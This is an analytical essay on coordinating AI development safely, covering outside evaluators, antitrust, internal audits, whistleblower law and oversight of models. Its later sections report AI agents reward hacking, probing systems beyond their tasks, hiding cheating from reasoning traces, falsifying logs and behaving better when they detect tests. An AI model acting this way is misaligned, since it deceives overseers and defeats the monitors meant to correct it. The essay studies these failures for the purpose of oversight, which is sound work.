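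Other companies responded quickly, though not all to the same proposal. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Developers would then be racing in private, where rivals find it hardest to see them. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, describes the dissent of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown because Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also opposed the idea, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

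Zuckerberg's position does not resolve the collective action problem, because a company that is willing to delay one release may still hurry if it expects its rivals to hurry. His position would be reasonable if each company suffered all the harm caused by its own carelessness.

### What the evaluators can see

Both companies have since let outsiders in, on different terms. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, as described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

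| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company computers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Information from conversations with staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publication |
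| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, still needs permission to publish.

Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied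 that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

These restrictions matter because an outsider would learn from colleagues' conversations that managers had ignored a warning. Staff may also hesitate to speak. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

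METR's first major finding about Anthropic came from a separate review that began before the September pledge. In November, after eleven weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and judged that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

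An evaluator therefore contradicted the company that had given it access, and the public learned of it. But even a rival that would gladly invest in safety alongside a careful Anthropic would be less confident after learning that the company had sped up while urging everyone to slow down. However, METR measured progress in capabilities, and a company can move faster while also spending more on safety.

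### Whom the evaluators answer to

Ostrom's monitors answered to all the users of the resource, and the nuclear inspectors worked for an institute that belonged to all the operators. But an AI evaluator has a separate agreement with each company it examines and has no obligation to that company's rivals, who learn only what it publishes. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could become a shared monitor, but the companies would have to agree on what it measures and let it compare them.

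| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute | AI evaluators in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mainly the members themselves | The institute, with staff from other operators | Outsiders chosen by each developer |
| Who learns the result | The trade association | All the chief executives and the insurer | The developer, and the public after redactions |
| Consequence of a bad result | Almost none | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, possible closure | Bad publicity |

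The companies also choose who examines them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, directly and already ran a joint business group with it. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms. A group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such ties.

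METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The connection is relevant, but METR's November findings were not what an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would have produced.

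Neither company's published terms include a sanction for a bad finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. An evaluator can publish, complain about redactions or leave in protest. Rivals have not agreed on any penalties, so they have no system of graduated sanctions.

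Job applicants may supply a mild punishment. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This resembles the farmer waiting at the canal, because an engineer with two good offers can punish one company by accepting the other and lose little. The punishment depends on applicants knowing what each company does and caring about it, and Amodei's evidence is his own experience as a recruiter.

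Heavier penalties would have to come from government. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Amodei wants legislation to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, says his proposals would also let the government block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk is unacceptable. A regulator with that power would back the evaluators as the nuclear regulator backed the institute.

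### Antitrust law

An agreement among rivals to slow down may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat coordinated pacing as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Exceptions, such as a statute on cooperative research, give only partial protection. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

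Several current and former officials think AI companies can cooperate on safety under existing law, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. A 2014 policy statement allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats, but it does not clearly cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a slowdown requires. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results. A company can learn from such tests how a rival's product behaves, but not how fast the rival is building the next one.

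Punishing competitors is even riskier than monitoring them. In the 1930s, an American guild of dress designers tried to stop shops from selling copies of its members' designs. It sent shoppers to look for copies, held hearings, fined members who broke its rules and organised a boycott of offending shops. In 1941, the Supreme Court upheld an order against the guild, even though the guild claimed to be preventing a wrong. AI companies that jointly cut off a careless rival would invite the same objection.

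The authorities have reason to be wary. Loupia recalls the European Union's case against German carmakers. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine by reporting the others. The carmakers agreed to provide less of something the public wanted. A pacing agreement is supposed to provide more, but a regulator may find it hard to tell the two kinds of agreement apart from the outside.

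Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for one, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be deeply suspicious of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they favour structured talks on safety. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes a familiar strategy of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else.

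The suspicion may be justified, but a request for regulation is poor evidence either way, because any developer caught in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to want a common rule, whether it is sincere or cynical. The details of the proposed rule are better evidence. For instance, a limit that applied only to the most advanced models would protect the leaders less than a requirement that every newcomer pay for a team of evaluators. Legislation would also reduce the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need to make an agreement with each other.

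### Trade secrets and outsiders

Information that would reassure a rival would often also help it race. Anthropic removed many details from METR's November report. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would risk giving others a road map. The second reason is a good one even from the public's point of view, but it is also convenient, since outsiders can't tell how much of the missing text would have helped a competitor.

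The nuclear institute handled a similar difficulty by keeping its reports confidential and sharing the grades. An AI evaluator could likewise tell every developer whether each of the others had stayed within an agreed limit, without saying how. The limit would have to be simple enough to give a clear yes or no, such as a cap on the computing power a company uses for capabilities research. The companies have not agreed on such a limit.

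Developers outside the agreement are the hardest problem. Nuclear operators needed a licence to run a plant, so they could not escape the regulator by leaving the institute, whereas an AI company can decline to take part. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, one outsider that cuts safety investment can make the agreement collapse. Members might tolerate an outsider that was years behind, but not one close to the lead.

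President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei's answer is to restrict China's supply of advanced chips and stop its companies from copying American models, according to The Indian Express in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This would give American companies more room to slow down, but it also gives Chinese developers another reason to see the agreement as a way of keeping them behind, which makes them less likely to join.

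## Overseeing staff inside a developer

A company in a race can set its own staff's pay, inspect their work, dismiss them, assign their tasks and decide who must approve the results, but it has none of these powers over its rival. Monitoring, bonding and incentive design therefore fit better inside a developer, where a principal can act on what it learns, than between developers, though whether they make AI safer depends on what that principal wants.

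### Oversight serves the employer's aims

Suppose developer A's engineers are more cautious than its owners. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the game, if the rival cuts safety investment, the owners get a payoff of 3 when the engineers cut it too and 1 when the engineers quietly continue their safety work. Closer supervision that stops this work therefore raises the owners' payoff by 2. Better oversight makes the engineers carry out the owners' aims more faithfully, even if competition has made those aims reckless.

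In the assurance version, owners want to invest in safety when their rival does. Closer supervision then makes the company safer because it restrains managers whose bonuses depend on an early release.

Developer A's oversight of its staff also affects what its rival does. Suppose the rival knows that developer A's owners have ordered their staff to invest, but that managers ignore such orders 40 percent of the time. The rival can then be only 60 percent confident that developer A will invest. It needs two-thirds confidence to invest itself, so it cuts. If developer A's oversight halves the failure rate, the rival's confidence rises to 80 percent and it invests. Companies willing to invest if their rivals do therefore need control over their own staff before they can rely on one another.

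Competition can also change the rules that overseers enforce. Anthropic lets its staff report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but since February 2026 the policy has contained no general commitment to pause. An employee might therefore have no breach to report, even if they believed that the company was pressing ahead with weak safeguards because its rivals were doing the same.

### Rewarding speed when care is hard to measure

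A bonus for one part of a job can draw effort away from the other parts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with teachers. If their pay depends on test scores, they may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking. An AI developer has a similar problem because it can easily tell whether a team met its release date, but a short list of flaws could mean either that the model is safe or that the team didn't search hard enough.

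In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee receives a salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. She does some work without a bonus, because work is not unpleasant up to a point. When the employer can measure speed exactly and care not at all, the best bonus for a unit of speed is

*α* = *S* − *dC*

Here *S* is the value of a unit of speed to the company, *C* is the value of a unit of care, and *d* is the amount of care that each extra unit of speed displaces.

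Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary provides 20 units of speed and 10 of care. For every 3 of bonus, she adds 4 units of speed and drops 2 of care, so *d* is one-half. A unit of speed is worth 6. The table shows what the company gains compared with a fixed salary, after compensating her for working harder.

| Bonus per unit of speed | Speed | Care | Gain if a unit of care is worth 6 | Gain if a unit of care is worth 12 |
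|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 8 | 6 | −6 |
| 6 | 28 | 6 | 0 | −24 |

If speed were her only task, the best bonus for the company to pay would be 6. The best bonus falls to 3 if care is worth as much as speed, and to zero if care is worth twice as much.

The company counts only its own share of the value of care. If a unit of care is worth 12 but half of that goes to outsiders who would escape an accident, the company chooses a bonus of 3, even though everyone would be better off in total with no bonus.

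A fixed salary can be best even when the employer can measure speed perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders extra for finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive. A builder in a hurry might neglect the details. Commercial buyers, who can specify and check quality more easily, often do include such terms in their contracts.

Besides weakening bonuses, a company can measure care better. If the company in the example could measure both tasks and paid 6 per unit of either, the engineer would provide 24 units of speed and 14 of care. The gain would be 24, four times what the best bonus for speed alone achieves. But the measure has to capture care itself, because a reviewer paid a bonus for each flaw she reported might report many trivial ones.

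The company can also assign building and safety review to different employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should make one person responsible for each task, and should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one employee and the hardest to another. An AI developer could pay its builders for speed and its safety reviewers a flat salary. This works less well where safety is hard to separate from building. A builder can save time by being less thorough, and the reviewer, who sees the finished model, may never learn of a shortcut in preparing its training data.

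An employer that cannot reward a task can make the alternatives less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain office rules against personal phone calls this way and expect more such restrictions where performance is hard to measure. A developer might bar a team from starting its next model until the review of the last one is complete, so that the team gains less by rushing its part of the review.

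### When supervisors side with the people they supervise

A reviewer on a flat salary has no financial reason to lie, but she may have other reasons. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the supervisor is a production engineer who samples the worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. The principal sees only that the pieces arrived. If there are no secret rewards, the principal can pay the engineer a flat salary and get an honest report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both can gain from hiding the faults. The principal then learns nothing from the engineer, whatever the pay, and might as well not employ one.

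These hidden rewards are rarely money, which would be easy to recognise as a bribe. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of French public bodies, where foremen tended to side with their workers and got a calmer workshop in return. Tirole expects such arrangements to last longest where people work together for years, because each can return the other's favours.

Suppose a team at an AI developer will share a bonus of 100 if its model passes review on time. If the reviewer finds a serious flaw, the team would give up as much as 100 to keep her quiet, perhaps by offering her computing time for her own project or co-authorship of a paper. If these favours are worth half as much to her as what the team gives up, she can gain up to 50 by staying silent. If there is a one-in-five chance that the company later finds out, she will refuse only if she would then lose more than 250.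 Halving the team's bonus would halve the loss needed to deter her. So besides drawing effort away from care, a strong reward for speed gives the team more to offer the reviewer.

Tirole suggests moving supervisors around, using outsiders who will not stay long, restricting gifts, and writing rules that leave the supervisor no discretion. Moving supervisors around is hard for an AI developer because few people know how to evaluate an advanced model. Fixed rules are also difficult. Anthropic used to list the controls it would require at future levels of capability, but it found such lists too rigid and now prefers to ask for a strong argument that the risk is low. An argument can take account of dangers that nobody foresaw, but somebody has to judge whether it is strong enough, which gives colleagues more room to be lenient with one another.

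Tirole's example is extreme because the principal never finds out how good the pieces were. A principal that eventually finds out can make the supervisor's pay depend on the result. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) also finds that a supervisor remains useful when she and the worker do not know everything about each other, presumably because they then find it harder to strike a bargain.

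### Internal audit

A developer can choose from several tools, which differ in what they uncover and whom they serve.

| Tool | What staff might otherwise hide | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Safety procedures that exist only on paper | The board |
| Separate approval of releases | Flaws that a team passes over to meet a deadline | Senior managers or the board |
| Access logs | Unauthorised copying or alteration of a model | Senior managers, or the board if the log covers them too |
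| Forfeitable pay | Shortcuts that come to light years later | The employer |
| Protected reporting | Problems that managers know about but do not pass on | The board for internal reports, the public for external ones |

An internal audit team examines whether a company's risk management, controls and governance work. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. In the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use, the first line makes the product and manages its risks. The second line gives the first specialist help and challenges it. Internal audit is the third line and takes no part in the company's core operations. A safety team that tests models and advises on their release is therefore not an internal audit team.

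Schuett expects internal auditors to find practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. They would also slow the company down, and senior managers might capture them. This is Tirole's problem one level higher in the company, since auditors work alongside executives every day and see the board a few times a year. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

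Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare three types of audit in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Audits of the models themselves reveal most about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, interfere most with releases and go out of date fastest. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay accurate for longer. Audits of governance, such as who can overrule a decision to block a release, are the cheapest and stay accurate longest, because companies seldom change these arrangements. Gomez and colleagues report that major models have appeared roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between annual audits. They favour different schedules for different types of audit, and a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists.

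Few developers have published evidence of an internal audit function. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies, and seven got 0 percent for internal audit. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25 percent for having a board committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and both got 90 percent. These scores measure what companies describe in public, so some may have audit teams they do not mention.

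The situation may have improved since. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for assessing their risk management and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The companies can choose who carries out the assessment. Signatories of the White House Accord also promised internal checks. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it follows its policy, but the policy does not specify who conducts them or whether the results go to the board.

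Internal auditors cannot replace external ones, because outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that are "checking their own homework", as Brundage and colleagues put it.

### Separate approval and access logs

If the people who build a model also decide whether to release it, their interest in finishing may affect how they read the test results. At Anthropic, specialists assess the risks and draft a report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

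This separates the builders from the people who approve their work, but the chief executive is also responsible for the company's commercial success. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway. This exception is sensible because competition is most likely to distort the executives' judgement in that situation. At OpenAI, a board committee has had the authority to delay releases since 2024, but a committee that hears only what executives tell it may seldom find a reason to use that authority.

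Access logs address a different risk, that an employee will steal a model or change it without permission. In 2024, Anthropic outlined plans, which it called non-binding, to require staff to give a reason and get a colleague's approval before accessing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Access would be temporary, and the company would plant fake weights to catch intruders. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic intends to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. For the most capable models, it recommends industry-wide controls that even a chief executive could not get around.

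Logs record actions such as opening a file, so they are a good way to enforce rules, but they don't show how carefully an engineer thought about a test result. They can also reveal which employee passed documents to a regulator, so a company that wants honest reports has to limit who can search the logs and for what reasons.

### Deferred pay

An employer can turn part of an employee's pay into a bond by deferring it, then cancelling it if she breaks a safety rule. Suppose a manager would earn a bonus of $200,000 by skipping a test to meet a deadline, and there is a 40 percent chance that the company will find out before her deferred pay is due. She is better off running the test only if she stands to forfeit more than $500,000.

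AI developers already pay many employees partly in shares that they receive over several years. These shares work as a safety bond only if employees lose them for carelessness. Shares alone reward whatever raises the company's value, so if investors expect whichever company releases a new system first to win the market, an engineer with shares has the same reason to hurry as the owners.

Developers can also use deferred pay to keep staff from speaking out. In 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Anthropic promises not to impose agreements that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and not to require anyone to keep such an agreement secret. But its policy does not make staff forfeit pay if they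 breach it.

If only one developer introduced forfeiture, it might lose engineers to rivals that paid without conditions. A rule that applied to all developers would remove this disadvantage. Since 2015, for instance, British regulators have required banks to keep the right to reclaim senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years.

### Whistleblowers

Staff often know about problems that no auditor has looked for. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer go to at least one board member. The board receives an update every quarter and is told promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. In February 2026, Anthropic also added a way for employees to ask informally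 whether something might be a breach. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024.

Internal reporting channels help a board that wants to know what its managers are hiding. They achieve little when the board itself has chosen to cut safety investment, because the reports go to people who already know. An employee then has to tell someone outside the company, and so acts as a monitor for the public.

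Speaking up benefits everyone, but only the person who does it suffers for it, so whistleblowing is itself a collective action problem. Suppose several employees know of a danger, and each would personally lose half as much by reporting it as she would gain from its disclosure. If only one employee knows, she reports it. If two know, each may hope that the other will, and in the symmetric equilibrium there is a 25 percent chance that neither does. With 200, the chance that nobody reports it is about 50 percent. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. This may therefore add less protection than you would expect from a group that large, though a larger group is also more likely to include somebody unusually brave. In a group of that size, halving the personal loss would halve the chance that nobody speaks.

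The law can lower that cost by forbidding retaliation.

| | California | United States (federal) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No general law on AI whistleblowers | Whistleblower Directive, extended to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Depends on the law that the employer broke | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
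| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI transparency law | Certain violations, such as securities fraud | Breaches of EU law in the fields it lists |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | Usually the agency that enforces the law in question | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |

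SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and inform directors every quarter. But it doesn't cover contractors or most engineers. An engineer who notices that a colleague has disabled a safeguard has less protection under SB 53 than a specialist whose job is to assess the danger, although other California laws may protect the engineer if she reports a crime.

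Federal law best protects an employee who reports a danger if it also involves another kind of wrongdoing. If a company lied to investors about its safety tests, for example, she could go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can protect whistleblowers and also pays them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities and public dangers even if these break no existing law.

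Oversight inside a developer can still go wrong. In one case from 2026, Anthropic's internal critics did not prevent the understatement that METR found in the company's public risk report, although the critics and METR may have read the evidence differently.

The other case involves the two OpenAI employees who blame their dismissal on their contact with outside evaluators. Even if they are right, SB 53 may not help them, because it does not protect disclosures to private evaluators. This is a serious gap, because developers now rely on such evaluators to learn what staff know. A company could close it by promising in its contracts not to punish staff for speaking to evaluators it has given access.

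Whistleblowers also make external penalties more effective. In the prisoner's dilemma version, if auditors detect half of all cuts in safety investment, a fine has to exceed 4 to deter them. If an employee also has an independent 20 percent chance of reporting a cut, the chance of detection rises to 60 percent, and a fine of about 3.4 is enough.

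## Overseeing models inside a developer

A developer has powers over its models that no employer has over staff. It can record every action a model takes, run the same model on the same task a thousand times, retrain it and switch it off. But it can't pay a model a salary or sue it, and nobody knows whether a model has anything to lose. Monitoring and testing therefore carry over from people to models more easily than incentives and bonds do.

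### Agency rent and AI risk

When a principal can't see what an agent does, the agent often earns more than it would have accepted. Economists call this excess "agency rent". Suppose an employee would accept 2 for the effort of working carefully, while careless work takes no effort. Careful work succeeds 80 percent of the time, and careless work succeeds 40 percent of the time. An employer who could see the effort would pay 2 for it. One who sees only the result has to offer a bonus of at least 5 for success, because a smaller one would not make the effort worthwhile. The employee then earns 4 on average, which includes a rent of 2. If careless work succeeded 60 percent of the time, the result would be weaker evidence of effort. The bonus would have to be 10, and the employee would earn 8 on average, including a rent of 6.

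The economist Robin Hanson used this idea to criticise a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which people delegate more and more decisions to AI systems. Some systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, others seek influence, and people gradually lose control of their future. Hanson took this to mean that agency rents would become enormous. Economists have studied agency problems for decades without finding rents on that scale, so he thinks those who consider AI radically different need to argue for that view.

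But in Christiano's scenario, AI systems could accumulate ordinary rents and use them later to gain power. Agency rent does not measure that later harm. For example, if an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, the employer's loss is not agency rent.

Agency theory is even less informative about accidents in which an AI system does something its designers never imagined. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a machine that people ask to make the oceans less acidic. It does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Most agency models rule out such surprises by assuming that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they can't show that the surprises are unlikely.

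Most agency models also assume that the principal can enforce the contract, and very few have an agent more capable than the principal. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the early race model, objected that our institutions may be too weak to enforce contracts with advanced AI. One reply is that people would stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce their terms, but this is doubtful in a race, where a company that stopped would fall behind. A better reply is that a developer controls a model mainly by training it, which does not require a court. Hanson thinks it is too easy to attack a theory for its assumptions, since all theories have them. He is right in general, but the dispute here is about whether people will understand and control their AI systems.

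### Objectives as incomplete contracts

No contract can cover everything that might happen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the objectives developers give AI systems are incomplete in the same way. Suppose an employer pays someone to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. The employee walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases, because law, custom and common sense fill the gap. A robot that earns reward only for delivering boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

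Adding a penalty for breaking vases would not prevent other kinds of damage in other rooms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore recommend research into AI systems that can fill such gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms around them. This would help with a system that does not know what its principal would want, but it would not be enough for one that can work this out and still does something else.

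### Why training reward is not pay

A bonus motivates an employee by offering something the employee already wants. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that bonuses can work for AI agents, because the agents may have no self-interest to appeal to. A developer could train an agent to care about its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that bonuses are supposed to resolve.

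In training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called a reward, but the model receives nothing it can keep or spend. An employee has no reason to chase a badly designed bonus once the employer withdraws it, whereas a badly designed training reward can leave the model with a disposition that remains after training ends.

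The grader can measure only a proxy for what the developer wants, such as whether a program passes certain tests. Suppose each pass scores 1, honest work passes 60 percent of the time, and a shortcut that fakes the result passes 90 percent of the time. Training then favours the shortcut. Now suppose a monitor catches a proportion *q* of shortcuts and each one caught scores −1. A shortcut then scores 0.9(1 − *q*) − *q* on average, or 0.9 − 1.9*q*, so honest work scores higher if the monitor catches at least 16 percent of shortcuts. But if the task is impossible, honest work always scores 0, and the monitor has to catch more than 47 percent for honest work to score higher. Even then, training may reinforce whichever shortcuts the monitor tends to miss.

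OpenAI found examples of this when it investigated the model that carried out most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library that it was not supposed to see. It got access to the original, copied it and earned a positive reward. In one of the training runs behind the model, agents probed systems beyond the limits of their tasks more and more often. OpenAI says it has fixed most such loopholes but cannot ensure that every training task is solvable in the intended way. A bonus for speed may also lead an engineer to neglect care, but she already had values of her own when she took the job, whereas training helps form a model's values.

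Developers and users can also try to influence a finished model by describing interests or payoffs in its instructions. Phelps and Ranson tested this in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Phelps summarises the results in *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*. In one experiment, the model had to choose a film for a user who preferred Nazi propaganda to a romantic comedy, and it chose the comedy every time. In another, it represented the oil company Shell while helping a customer who preferred an electric car. It sometimes chose a petrol-driven Porsche when only Shell would see its explanation, but was more likely to choose an electric Tesla when the customer would see it.

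The second experiment suggests that a model's choices can depend on who will see its reasons, as an employee's choices might. However, neither experiment offered its model a reward, and both models are long out of date.

Later researchers have given models explicit payoffs. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's models cooperated much less when the game was likely to end soon, while OpenAI's tended to keep cooperating. Some models respond to payoffs, but a developer cannot assume that a new model will do so.

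### What logs and reasoning traces reveal

An employer sees little of how an employee reaches a decision. Many AI models, by contrast, write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can store this reasoning trace along with a log of the model's actions. Kolt considers AI agents more transparent than people in some ways, partly because researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with a person.

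A monitor can catch much more misbehaviour if it can read a model's reasoning traces. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one OpenAI model check another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the traces and 60 percent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then tried penalising traces that revealed an intention to cheat. The model continued to cheat but learned to leave its intentions out of the traces. A developer that trains a model against its traces can therefore lose the ability to detect cheating from them.

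Even without such training, traces can omit what influenced the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

The two studies are compatible. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but it may need to write out a complicated plan to carry it out. Traces are therefore probably most informative about misconduct that takes a lot of planning.

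The evidence from the Hugging Face incident is consistent with this. OpenAI found that its models wrote very openly in their traces about trying to deceive the automated grader. The records of their actions were less reliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7 percent. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The falsified entries METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones, so logs can be trusted only if the agent cannot alter them.

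### Testing a model before use

A developer can test the exact model it intends to use, as often as it likes. This makes screening much more powerful than it is for an employer interviewing a job applicant, unless the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models were asked to tell apart 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. People would do so 92 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

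Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in a hundred. If it behaved the same way in tests, a developer that ran 300 of them would have only a 5 percent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in those, the chance would rise to 74 percent. The developer would need to run ten times as many tests to bring it back down to 5 percent.

A model's behaviour also depends on the setting it runs in. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how often its agents broke into systems outside their task. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the agents ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's released products. This preliminary result is reassuring about those products, but it also shows that a test in one setting can be a poor guide to behaviour in another.

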